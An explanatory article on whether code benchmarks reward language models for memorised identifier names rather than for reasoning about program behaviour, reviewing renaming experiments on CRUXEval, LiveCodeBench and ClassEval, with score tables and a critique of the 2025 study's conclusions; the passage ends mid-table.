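# Do code benchmarks reward language models for remembered names or for reasoning about programs?

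## What do code benchmarks measure, and what do names do in a program?

A code benchmark is a set of programming tasks with automatically graded answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, which learn by predicting text in huge collections of prose and source code. In some tasks the model writes new code, and in others it has to predict an existing program's result, describe the program, find it among others or fix it. People often take a high score on those tasks as a sign that the model understands code.

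The programs in these tasks contain names such as `total` or `makeSmallestPalindrome`. They would run the same with meaningless names, but a language model processes the names too, so a name can hint at the right answer, and a distinctive name can match code from the model's training data. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested models on renamed programs and concluded that current benchmarks "reward memorization of naming patterns rather than genuine semantic reasoning". That conclusion combines a measurement, an explanation of the measurement and a judgment about the benchmarks, and each could be right or wrong independently of the others.

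### Names, binding and renaming

An identifier is a name that the programmer chose for a variable, function, class or module. This short Python function has four of them:

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price > 10:
            result = result + price
    return result
```

The function adds up only the prices above 10, so it returns 32 for the list `[5, 12, 20]`. A reader who went by the function's name alone would add up the whole list and answer 37.

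Nothing in Python's rules concerns the meaning of a name. In the words of the Python documentation's *Execution model*, "Names refer to objects", and an operation known as binding sets up the link. Function definitions, parameters, assignments and loop headers all bind names. When the interpreter later meets a name, it looks for the binding in the nearest enclosing scope, a scope being the stretch of program in which a binding is visible. If someone replaces a name everywhere with another that the program does not yet use, every occurrence still leads to the same binding, and the program behaves as before. Here is the function with neutral names, and then with a misleading one:

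```python
def f1(v1):
    v2 = 0
    for v3 in v1:
        if v3 > 10:
            v2 = v2 + v3
    return v2

def count_items(items):
    count = 0
    for item in items:
        if item > 10:
            count = count + item
    return count
```

Both functions return 32 on `[5, 12, 20]`. The names in `f1` give no hint of that. The name `count_items` suggests counting, so a reader relying on it would guess 3, or perhaps 2 if they noticed the filter. A naming cue is the information a name carries about a program's purpose or behaviour. A semantics-preserving renaming replaces names consistently without changing the program's behaviour.

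The replacement must be consistent. If a tool renames the parameter `prices` but misses the same word in the loop header, Python stops with a `NameError`. A name clash is worse because the program may still run but return the wrong value. If the tool renames `price` to `result`, a name already in use, the loop overwrites the running sum at every step and the function returns 40.

Some names also do more than connect a use to its binding. Python programs can look up their own parts using strings, a practice that programmers call reflection. Real Python's *getattr()* gives the example of an object `jane` with an attribute `age`, where `getattr(jane, "age")` returns 25. If a programmer renames the attribute but doesn't change the string, the call fails, or returns the default without an error if one was supplied. `eval()` and `exec()` raise the same problem on a larger scale, since they run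 a whole string as code. A leading underscore can also affect what a program does, because `from ... import *` skips names that begin with one unless the module lists its exports explicitly.

Renaming can break code when a name is also used outside the program. If a function calls `append` or a routine from an external library, changing the name in the call but not in the library breaks the call. Similarly, the test `assert total([5, 12, 20]) == 32` fails once `total` has been renamed `f1`, even though the function is still correct. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) therefore change the name in both the function and the test in their renaming framework, Face/Off. They leave external names alone in their standard setting, exclude cases where a name affects lookup while the program runs, and compare the parsed structure of the two versions to confirm that only the names differ. Without such precautions,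 an experiment would count broken programs as model failures and make names look more important than they are.

### The tasks and how evaluators mark them

In output prediction, the model receives a program and an input and must state the output without running the program. *CRUXEval*, by Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), is a widely used benchmark for this task. They had a language model, Code Llama 34B, write functions around 69 standard Python methods for text, lists and dictionaries, then ran the functions to get the true outputs. After filtering out heavy arithmetic and long computations, they kept 800 functions of 3 to 13 lines, which they judged a good programmer could work through in about a minute. One function strips any letters "a" from the end of a string and then any letters "e". On `"xxxxaaee"`, GPT-4 answered `"xxxx"`. The right answer is `"xxxxaa"`, because the string ends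 in "e" and the first step therefore removes nothing.

Every function in CRUXEval is named `f`, which removes one naming cue, although local variables such as `count` and library methods such as `rstrip` keep their descriptive names. The output-prediction part of *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) is closer to ordinary code. Its 479 samples come from people's solutions to 85 problems on the programming site LeetCode, and a function may well have a name like `makeSmallestPalindrome`. In both sets, a program marks the model's answer by running the function and comparing the results.

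Researchers often call this skill reasoning. *CodeReasoner* (2025) describes output prediction as "forward reasoning" and the reverse task, finding an input that produces a given output, as "backward reasoning". The word implies something about how the model reached its answer, but the marking program checks only whether the answer is 32.

The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt. Models give different answers on different runs, so evaluators typically sample several answers per task and average. With $N$ tasks, $n$ attempts at each, and $c_i$ correct attempts at task $i$,

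$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{n}$$

A model that gets one task right in 9 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10 has a pass@1 of 60% across the two tasks. Pass@3 and pass@5 are more lenient because they require only one correct answer among three or five attempts. The renaming drop is the score on the original programs minus the score on the renamed copies, in percentage points.

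A small drop in score after renaming may be noise. Gu and colleagues estimated that the choice of which 800 functions to include moves a model's score by about 1.5 points, while the randomness of the model's own answers adds only around 0.2. Noise from the choice of programs shrinks with the square root of their number, so a benchmark of 100 programs would have about four points of it. Testing a model on original and renamed versions of the same programs helps, since a program that is hard under one set of names will tend to be hard under the other, but a drop of two or three points on a small set is still weak evidence that the names mattered.

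Summarisation has no single right answer. The model writes a sentence or two about what a piece of code does, and the evaluator compares it with a reference description, either by counting shared words and phrases or by having another language model grade the match. For the function above, "adds up the prices over 10" would be a good summary, while "returns the total of the prices" matches the function's name but leaves out the filter.

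In code search, a model ranks a collection of functions by how well they fit a plain-language description. Shen and colleagues score the rankings with mean reciprocal rank. Each query scores 1 if the right function comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and 1/3 if it comes third, and these scores are averaged over all queries.

In program repair, the model has to correct a faulty program. Jain and colleagues include a version in which the model first tries to solve a problem by writing a program. If the program fails, the model receives the problem statement, its program and the error or failing test, and tries again. For example, if the specification asked for the total of all prices of 10 or more, `total([10, 12])` should return 22. The function returns 12, and changing `>` to `>=` repairs it. A program counts as correct if it passes all the tests, however the model produced it.

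Issue-fixing benchmarks test repair within a whole software project. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) in 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept accepted changes that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests, provided that at least one test failed before the change and passed after it. That left 2,294 tasks. For each, the model gets the text of the issue and the entire codebase, on average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, and must produce a patch, a list of edits. The developers' own patches change 33 lines on average, so much of the work is finding where to make the edits. The model's patch succeeds if it passes both the issue's tests and the tests of existing behaviour.

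The best model in 2023 resolved under 2% of these tasks. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, lists later benchmarks in the same format, including SWE-bench Verified, which has more reliable tasks, and SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and harder ones. Unlike CRUXEval's tasks, these come from popular public projects, so models could have trained on the projects' class and function names, the issues and often the developers' fixes.

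### Two kinds of information in one text

The idea that language models would do well on code at all goes back to Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*. Programming languages allow endless variety, they argued, but the programs people actually write are "mostly simple and rather repetitive", and so a statistical model can predict them. This became known as the naturalness hypothesis. To test it they removed the comments from ten Java projects and trained n-gram models, which guess the next token (a word or symbol) from the few before it. Their measure was cross-entropy, the model's average surprise per token:

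$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(a_i \mid a_1 \ldots a_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model assigned to the token $a_i$ that came next. For English text, the surprise stayed close to 8 bits even with long contexts, like choosing among about 250 equally likely words. For Java, it fell below 2 bits in some cases, like choosing among fewer than four equally likely options.

Hindle and colleagues tested whether Java's stricter grammar explained why it was more predictable than English. They trained a model on one project and tested it on the other nine. All ten projects share the same grammar, so if grammar explained the result, code from another project should have predicted a project about as well as its own code did. But each project was most predictable from its own code, which they attributed to its vocabulary and habitual patterns. The vocabulary consists largely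 of identifiers, so names could help even the crude models of 2012 predict code.

Le and colleagues credit this 2012 paper for the idea of a naming channel in code, but its claim was about predictability, and the idea of two channels developed later. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) restated the hypothesis, starting from the premise that software is a form of human communication. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) described code as having a human-machine channel and a human-human channel, and Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints*, developed this into a theory of how the two constrain each other. The formal channel consists of the operations and their order, which determine what the program does, and the natural language channel consists of names and comments. Barr (2022), in *Dual Channel Constraints and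 Natural Type Inference*, wrote that developers read both channels, while a processor handles only the formal one.

Renaming experiments use this split. They hold the formal channel constant, vary the other channel and look for a change in the model's answers. The split can also be used in training. *NatGen* (2022) describes a model trained to turn deliberately awkward code back into code a developer would write, without changing its behaviour.

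### Reasoning, recall and guessing

Semantic reasoning here means working out an answer from what the code does. The answer then changes when the behaviour changes and stays the same when only the names change. If the threshold in `total` changes from 10 to 15, the right answer for `[5, 12, 20]` becomes 20, and a model that follows the code will give 20 whether the function is called `total`, `f1` or `count_items`.

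Memorisation means that a model has stored particular programs, answers or patches from its training data. A model that had stored this function together with its test could reply "32" without computing anything, and might still reply "32" after the threshold changed. Contamination means that the training data contains benchmark items or their solutions. This makes memorisation possible but not certain, because models do not retain everything they train on.

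Jain and colleagues found a sign of contamination when they sorted problems by release date. A DeepSeek base model wrote correct programs for roughly 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none of those from September 2023, around the time of the model's release. Prior exposure to the older problems is a likelier cause than harder problems in the later months, because several other models showed no such drop over the same period and scores on problems from a second contest site, AtCoder, stayed fairly steady.

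A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer on the usual test items but does not determine it. The word "total" is a shortcut because, in most code, a function with that name adds up everything it receives. A model that has learned this will often be right, but here it will wrongly output 37. It can make that mistake without having seen this function or any benchmark, so relying on names is different from memorising test items, even though both can raise a score without any semantic reasoning.

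The claim that benchmarks reward remembered names breaks into three questions. The first is whether scores depend on names. Renaming experiments can answer this directly, and the answer may differ by task and by model. Renaming can even raise scores. A model that relies on names does worse on `total(prices)` than on the same function renamed `f1`, because the original name is slightly wrong. Renaming lowers the average score on a benchmark only if the benchmark's names are mostly accurate, or at least familiar.

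A drop from 80% to 70% after renaming does not by itself show that memorisation is the cause. The new names may have blocked the recall of a stored solution, removed an accurate hint, or led a model that was tracing the code to mix up `v1` and `v2`. Telling these apart takes further experiments, with new inputs or with programs that no model can have seen.

Whether the benchmark therefore measures the wrong thing depends on what its users want to learn from the score. In output prediction, the code and the input fully determine the answer, so a score that changes with the names measures something besides the ability to follow code. In summarisation, by contrast, a model that fails to mention prices after the renaming has lost real evidence about the program, because nothing in `f1` shows that the numbers are prices.

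## What did the 2025 study behind the claim find?

Le and colleagues tested language models on summarisation and output prediction, using the same code with its original names and with new ones. Scores on both tasks fell when the names changed. The claim that benchmarks reward memorisation comes from the fall in output prediction, where names should make no difference. Le and colleagues then added a smaller experiment to look for memorised answers directly.

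### Four ways to rename a program

Le and colleagues used four renaming schemes. One replaces each identifier with a numbered placeholder that still shows what kind of thing it is, such as `class1`, `method1` or `var2`. Another borrows terms from an unrelated field, so that a program about shopping might contain `adrenaline_fd` and `glucagon_d6`. A third gives false hints, for instance by calling a summing function `compute_max`. The last uses strings that look almost identical. It would turn the function `total`, which adds up prices above 10, into something like this:

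```python
def l1l1l1(l1l11l):
    l1l1ll = 0
    for l11ll1 in l1l11l:
        if l11ll1 > 10:
            l1l1ll = l1l1ll + l11ll1
    return l1l1ll
```

The function still returns 32 on `[5, 12, 20]`, but a reader has to compare the variable names character by character to tell which holds the running sum and which holds the current price.

All four schemes remove the original names, so each should block recall that depends on them. Three replace the names with placeholders, medical terms or misleading names, which are easy to tell apart. The fourth uses look-alike strings, which are harder to tell apart, so a model may confuse the variables even if it never relied on the original names.

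The programs came from two benchmarks, ClassEval and LiveCodeBench. ClassEval is a collection of Python classes that tests whether models can write a whole class from a description. One class, `AccessGatewayFilter`, checks incoming web requests for authentication and keeps an access log, and its names describe its job much as names do in ordinary business software. The LeetCode solutions in LiveCodeBench often have a descriptive function name but single-letter variable names such as `s`, `n` and `c`.

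Four models took the output-prediction test: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. None of them is a reasoning model (one trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering), but they were prompted to work step by step.

### Summaries without names

For ClassEval, Le and colleagues asked for a summary of the class and each of its methods. For LiveCodeBench, they asked for the main thing the function does. A language model then compared each summary with a reference description and scored the summary from 1 to 5. Under the scoring instructions, "Reverses a list" gets a 1 if the reference describes sorting, and "Converts JSON text into a dict object" gets a 5 if the reference has the same meaning in different words.

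GPT-4o's score on ClassEval classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 without the original names. If these figures are the marks rescaled to 100, the average mark fell from about 4.4, between "good" and "excellent", to 2.9, slightly below "fair". With the original names, the summaries typically stated a class's purpose, such as implementing caching, but after renaming, many described the control flow line by line. Such a description can be completely accurate and still get a low mark, because the reference describes what the class is for.

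On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o's score fell only slightly, from 73.4 to 70.1. Le and colleagues illustrate this with `makeSmallestPalindrome`, which compares the first character of a string with the last, the second with the second to last, and so on, and writes the smaller of each pair in both places. The model summarized the code as turning a string into a palindrome, regardless of the names. The operations alone are enough to work that out, but not to work out that a filter in `class1` guards a web gateway.

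Le and colleagues conclude that ClassEval is the better test of whether a model grasps a program's intent, and that contest code may be too easy for this purpose. But renaming removes only recall that depends on names, so a small drop in score doesn't show that the model read the code carefully. For example, `makeSmallestPalindrome` solves a public LeetCode problem, and a model that has seen many solutions to it might recognise the algorithm by its structure.

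### Output prediction

For this test, Le and colleagues kept only the more complex programs, as measured by cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code. For a single function, this is the number of decision points plus one, so `total`, which has one loop and one condition, has a complexity of 3. The researchers required at least 6 for LiveCodeBench, which left 96 solutions, and at least 15 for ClassEval, which left 37 classes. The models had to simulate each program in writing and then complete an assertion with the value it would produce.

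These are the pass@1 scores, in per cent:

| Programs | Model | Original names | Placeholders | Look-alikes | Unrelated field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval | GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| ClassEval | Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| ClassEval | DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| ClassEval | Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
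| LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Scores were lower after renaming in 31 of the 32 comparisons. The exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 2.3 points higher on ClassEval with placeholders. The drops ranged from 0.2 points for DeepSeek V3 with medical terms on ClassEval to 23.8 for Llama 4 Maverick with look-alikes on LiveCodeBench. The change was under 3 points in 11 comparisons and over 10 in 7.

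Le and colleagues describe these results in two incompatible ways. In the abstract they report "consistent reductions" on execution tasks, but in the conclusion they call behaviour-level results "largely invariant except where names are semantically active". The first description fits the table better, though it omits how small many of the reductions are. The exception in the second doesn't help much, because if a "semantically active" name is one that affects what the program does, a renaming that preserves behaviour should not have changed it.

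They also make the effect on LiveCodeBench sound more uniform than it is. They write that nearly all models have double-digit drops there. Three of the four models drop by at least ten points under at least one scheme, but only 6 of the 16 comparisons show a drop that large, and DeepSeek V3 never loses more than 7.5 points.

### Which drops are larger than noise?

Le and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the samples are small. One ClassEval class is worth 2.7 points, so GPT-4o's drop of 6.4 points with placeholders is between two and three classes, and Llama 4 Maverick's rise is less than one. Suppose three classes passed with the old names and failed with the new ones, and none did the reverse. If the names had no effect, each result would be equally likely to change in either direction, so all three would change in the same direction one time in four. Most of the ClassEval drops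 are about this size, but DeepSeek V3's drop of 20.7 points with look-alikes is nearly eight classes, which is much harder to explain by chance.

Judging by the printed percentages, the LiveCodeBench test seems to have had more items than programs. Every score is a multiple of 1/147, truncated to one decimal place: 82.9% is 122 out of 147, 75.5% is 111, and 99.3% is 146. Le and colleagues write that they averaged five runs of each sample, but five runs of 96 programs would give multiples of 1/480, none of which comes out as 75.5%. They probably tested some of the 96 programs on more than one input and reported scores from one set of answers instead of an average.

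Converting the scores back to whole items makes it easier to judge whether the losses could be chance. Qwen3-Coder got 146 of the 147 items right with the original names and 130 with look-alikes, so at least 16 items went from right to wrong and at most one went the other way. If the names made no difference, the changes should split roughly evenly between the two directions. DeepSeek V3 fell from 146 to 135, GPT-4o from 122 to 101 and Llama 4 Maverick from 118 to 83, and these losses are also too large for chance. Items that share a program are not fully independent, which weakens the calculation somewhat, but only a lot of overlap could explain losses this lopsided.

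Some other differences are very small. DeepSeek V3's drop from 99.3 to 98.6 with placeholders and GPT-4o's drop from 82.9 to 82.3 with misleading names each amount to one benchmark item.

The larger losses remained even when models had three attempts. Llama 4 Maverick's pass@3 on LiveCodeBench was 90.4% with the original names and 69.3% with look-alike names, so with the look-alikes it failed all three attempts on about three items in ten. A model that only made occasional mistakes would usually have got at least one of the three right.

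### What the pattern across schemes suggests

Averaged over the four models, the drops in points were:

| Scheme | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| Look-alikes | 9.3 | 14.1 |
| Unrelated field | 1.8 | 9.4 |
| Misleading | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Look-alike names lowered accuracy the most on both benchmarks. Trouble keeping the variables apart would explain this, even if the models had no memory of the original programs. It is an extreme case of the accuracy loss that unfamiliar names cause even on programs a model has never seen. Confusion between similar names can't explain all of the losses, because placeholders are easy to tell apart and still lowered Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy by 14.9 points on LiveCodeBench. But the main examples in the discussion, DeepSeek V3's fall to 69.3% and Llama 4 Maverick's to 56.4%, both come from the look-alike scheme.

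Misleading names did the least harm of all on LiveCodeBench, which is a more puzzling result. If the models took their answers from what names mean, false names should have hurt more than empty ones like `method1`, because a false name like `compute_max` suggests a wrong answer. The models seem to have followed the code despite the false hints, at least on those programs.

One comparison favours memorisation, though a loss of readability could also explain it. After renaming, scores fell less on average on ClassEval than on LiveCodeBench, whose programs come from public contest problems. If the models had lost useful hints about purpose, ClassEval's scores should have fallen further, because its names are richer. The larger drop on LiveCodeBench is what one would expect if renaming blocked the recall of familiar solutions, and Jain and colleagues had already found signs of contamination in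 the older LeetCode problems. But contest code also had more readability to lose. Names like `s` and `n` are very easy to track, and the look-alike and medical schemes replaced them with long, odd ones.

GPT-4o's summaries on LiveCodeBench hardly got worse after renaming, so the model could apparently still tell what a renamed function was for. Yet its score for predicting outputs fell by up to 14.2 points. Misunderstanding the program's purpose is therefore an unlikely cause. Errors in tracing the code could explain the drop, as could the loss of memorized answers.

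Le and colleagues print an example in which GPT-4o works through a program with its original names and again with look-alikes, and reaches the correct value of 7.0 both times. They ask why the average falls if the model can reason line by line like this, and offer as "one possibility" that it occasionally relies on "memorized associations keyed by familiar identifiers". An example with a right answer can't show whether that explanation is correct. The failures would be more informative, because the model wrote out its steps, and a reader could see if one of them used the wrong variable.

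### The test for memorised answers

Le and colleagues tested the memorisation hypothesis by changing the inputs. A model that has memorised the answer for a familiar program may still give that answer when the input has changed.

The procedure had four steps:

1. GPT-4o generated new inputs for each program, chosen so that the correct output differed from the one in the benchmark.
2. Le and colleagues removed programs with only a few possible outputs, such as `True` and `False`, where a match could easily be a coincidence.
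3. The models predicted the outputs for the new inputs, with the original names, with look-alikes and with misleading names.
4. Le and colleagues counted how often a prediction equalled the old output.

For the function `total`, the benchmark input might be `[5, 12, 20]`, with the output 32. On the new input `[8, 15, 30]`, the correct answer is 45. A model that replied 32 would add one to the count.

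On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave the old answer 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alikes and twice with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick did so 9, 5 and 3 times, and DeepSeek V3 never did. Old answers were rare on ClassEval, where DeepSeek V3 gave two with the original names and none after renaming, and Llama 4 Maverick gave none at all. Le and colleagues conclude from these results that variable names act as "keys" to stored pairs of code and output, an effect they call identifier leakage.

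These matches are the study's best evidence for memorisation, because a model following the code would have no reason to produce them. Le and colleagues consider the probability of chance matches negligible. That may be too confident, since a match can arise without memory or a random guess. If the new input were `[5, 12, 20, 11]`, the correct answer would be 43, and a model that overlooked the last item would output 32. Values such as 0, 1 or an empty list are also common outputs in contest problems, and a filter for `True` and `False` may not remove them. A comparison with freshly written programs would have shown how many matches arise in these ways.

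But slips of this kind should become more common when the names are harder to follow, whereas the matches became rarer. For GPT-4o, they fell from 13 to 2. If the names had no effect, a split of 13 to 2 would occur less than one time in a hundred, even if no program appears in both counts, assuming that each match comes from a different program. The counts for Llama 4 Maverick are too low to show much on their own. So GPT-4o had probably memorized some LiveCodeBench answers, and the original names probably helped it reproduce them.

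How often this happens is much less certain, because Le and colleagues report the counts without the number of trials. If each of the 96 programs had one new input, 13 matches would be about 14% of the trials. With five inputs per program, they would be under 3%. The filtering in the second step also reduces the number of trials by an unknown amount.

### Did lost recall cause the drops?

Stored answers could exist without having much effect on the benchmark scores. If the loss of recall explained the renaming drops, a scheme that suppressed more old answers should have lowered accuracy more. The LiveCodeBench results show the opposite:

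| Model | New names | Old answers, before and after renaming | Renaming drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Look-alikes | 13 → 5 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4o | Misleading | 13 → 2 | 0.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Look-alikes | 9 → 5 | 23.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Misleading | 9 → 3 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Look-alikes | 0 → 0 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Misleading | 0 → 0 | 2.1 |

Misleading names removed nearly all of GPT-4o's old answers but lowered its benchmark score by only one item. Look-alikes lowered it by 21 items, even though they left more of the old answers in place. DeepSeek V3 showed no sign of recall on these programs, yet look-alikes still lowered its score by 7.5 points. The loss of stored answers was therefore not the main reason look-alikes did so much damage. Recall plausibly contributed so little because GPT-4o could work out most of its stored answers anyway.

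The old-answer test has a limitation that favours Le and colleagues' claim. It detects only the crudest kind of memory, a stored output repeated for the wrong input. A model might instead recognise `makeSmallestPalindrome` as a LeetCode problem, remember what the problem asks for, and solve it for whatever string it receives. Given `"egcfe"`, it would correctly answer `"efcfe"` without tracing the code, and it would do just as well on new inputs. The test would miss this, so a low count doesn't rule out that familiar names help in a broader way.

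Le and colleagues compared the predictions on the new inputs with both the correct new outputs and the old ones, but they report only the matches with the old outputs. Accuracy on the new inputs would have been more informative. If stored answers had been raising the scores, a model should do worse on new inputs of similar difficulty when the programs keep their original names, but about as well as before when they are renamed. The drop from renaming would then shrink. If the drop stayed the same, stored answers could not be its cause.

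The abstract also states the claim more strongly than the discussion of the experiments does. According to the discussion, a model "may occasionally" rely on memorised associations, and benchmarks "risk overestimating" reasoning ability. The results support both statements. The abstract's claim about memorisation is unqualified, and it is hard to reconcile with the results for DeepSeek V3, which got at least 97% of the LiveCodeBench items right under three of the four renaming schemes.

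### ClassEval-Obf

Le and colleagues also released ClassEval-Obf, a version of ClassEval with every identifier renamed under the four schemes, which they present as a more reliable measure of execution reasoning. To support this, they reran output prediction on the complex classes and compared the scores with original and renamed identifiers. Most differences were between 3 and 7 per cent, and some were close to zero or slightly in favour of the renamed code. They conclude that the new dataset reduces the performance drops seen on the original ClassEval and can prevent models from "overfitting to naming cues".

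The comparison can't show this because measuring a renaming drop takes both datasets, so ClassEval has no drop of its own for ClassEval-Obf to reduce. The differences are also in about the same range as in the main experiment, where the average ClassEval drop was 3.8 points for GPT-4o, 6.2 for Qwen3-Coder, 6.7 for DeepSeek V3 and 2.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. A test set also doesn't prevent a model from overfitting unless someone trains the model on it.

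According to the abstract, ClassEval-Obf also "reduces inflated performance gaps". If this refers to gaps between models, the main results don't support the claim. On ClassEval, the best and worst models are 16.0 points apart with the original names. The gap is 16.2 points with placeholders, 18.0 with look-alikes, 14.7 with medical terms and 17.7 with misleading names.

The order of the models changes with the scheme. DeepSeek V3 comes second with the original names and with placeholders, first with medical terms and with misleading names, and last with look-alikes. Some of these differences are within the noise, but the fall to last place is larger than a point or two. Averaging the four ClassEval-Obf schemes would mix a test of following code with a test of telling similar strings apart.

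The dataset can still be useful because it lets other researchers repeat the measurements on the same renamed programs and prevents a model from using an informative class name to answer. To show that it measures reasoning better, researchers could rename the programs a second time, replacing the placeholders with others that are equally easy to read. This should barely change the scores, while the first renaming, which removed the original names, should lower them more.

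## Do other experiments find the same drop, including in newer models?

Renaming tests are older than current models. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) rewrote code without changing its behaviour and checked whether models could still complete it. *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that CodeBERT, a small model from 2020, did worse at analysing programs when the names in them were nonsensical or misleading. Today's models are far more capable, so those results are out of date.

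Later studies of output prediction cover more programs and models than Le and colleagues did. Most models lose some accuracy when the names change, usually a few points. The loss can exceed 15 points when models have to answer immediately, and it almost disappears in several reasoning models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lost 23 points, but the new names were probably not the main cause.

### Which names matter?

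Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CODECRASH*, tested 17 models on the 1,279 questions that make up CRUXEval and the output-prediction part of LiveCodeBench. They removed comments, standardised the formatting, and replaced the names of functions, parameters and variables with placeholders such as `f1` and `Var_1`, then ran each renamed program to confirm that it still worked. The models had to answer in at most 200 tokens, without first working through the program in writing.

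Renaming alone cost an average of 2.4 points on CRUXEval and 8.2 on LiveCodeBench. These are the results for six of the models, in per cent and percentage points:

| Model | CRUXEval, original names | Renaming drop | LiveCodeBench, original names | Renaming drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.5 | 1.7 | 73.8 | 16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.9 | 2.7 | 67.8 | 16.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0 | 2.3 | 66.0 | 18.1 |
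| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 2.7 | 64.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.5 | 5.4 | 50.7 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.2 | 3.5 | 44.3 | 0.4 |

Lam and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to function names. CRUXEval already calls every function `f`, so renaming can only remove the names of parameters and local variables. On LiveCodeBench, renaming also removes function names like `minimumCost`. That function goes through a string and adds the distance to the nearer end wherever two neighbouring characters differ. Its variables are called `s`, `i` and `ans`, so the function's name is almost the only informative one. The difference between the benchmarks suggests that models rely more on function names than on variable names.

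But the two benchmarks differ in other ways too. LiveCodeBench's programs solve public contest problems, so even a vague name like `minimumCost` might help a model recall the problem. The programs are also more complex than CRUXEval's, which could make unfamiliar variable names harder to keep track of. A cleaner test would compare two copies of LiveCodeBench, one with only the functions renamed and the other with only the variables renamed.

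The contrast doesn't hold for every model either. Four of the 17, Gemini 1.5 Flash and three large Llama models, lost more on CRUXEval than on LiveCodeBench. The three models with the highest original scores on LiveCodeBench had the three largest drops. They may have learned more from names during training, or they may have had more right answers to lose. Renaming also changes how the models compare. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led Llama 3.1 405B by 23 points with the original names and by only 10 with placeholders.

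Lam and colleagues see another sign of reliance on names in an experiment with dead code, meaning code that never runs or has no effect on the result. Adding it lowered scores by 8.0 points on CRUXEval but only 3.9 on LiveCodeBench, which they attribute to the meaningful names still present in LiveCodeBench. When they combined dead code with renaming and needlessly complicated conditions, LiveCodeBench had the larger drop, 15.5 points against 13.2. This reversal is weaker evidence for their explanation than it looks, because adding up the separate drops from the three changes already gives 14.0 points for LiveCodeBench and 11.8 for CRUXEval. LiveCodeBench's larger drop from renaming is enough to explain the reversal, even if names have no special role in spotting dead code.

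### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

A model that must answer immediately can't write down intermediate values, so hints from names are especially useful. When Lam and colleagues told the models to work step by step instead, scores on the original programs rose sharply. Across the two benchmarks, GPT-4o went from 68.8% to 91.8% and DeepSeek V3 from 67.8% to 89.5%.

For the step-by-step runs, Lam and colleagues report the combined change to the code (renaming, complicated conditions and dead code) instead of renaming alone. They express the loss as a share of the original score:

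| Model | Loss when answering directly | Loss when working step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.2% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 21.4% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.3% | 27.6% |
| Average of all 17 models | 24.6% | 14.6% |

The strongest models benefited most from step-by-step prompting, while the smallest Llama model lost a larger share of its score than it did with direct answers. The final version of *CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average loss of 23.2% with direct answers and 13.8% with step-by-step prompting. Both figures also cover misleading comments and hints, so they don't measure the effect of renaming alone. In their conference slides, Lam and colleagues call the gains in robustness limited, which is fair as an average but understates GPT-4o's improvement.

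A rough comparison with Le and colleagues, whose models also worked step by step, indicates how this affects the loss from renaming alone. DeepSeek V3 lost 16.4 points on LiveCodeBench with placeholders when it answered directly, but only 0.7 in the step-by-step test by Le and colleagues. GPT-4o lost 9.6 points when it answered directly and 7.4 in the step-by-step test. Le and colleagues used only the more complex programs, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but writing out the steps seems to have nearly removed DeepSeek V3's dependence on names while leaving much of GPT-4o's in place.

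Lam and colleagues also tested three reasoning models, one of them at two settings. These are the LiveCodeBench results for the combined change:

| Model | Original score | Change in points | Average tokens before | Average tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0 | −0.6 | 240 | 543 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0 | −0.2 | 1,084 | 2,632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8 | −1.3 | 906 | 1,618 |
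| QwQ-32B | 99.0 | −0.2 | 1,518 | 2,488 |

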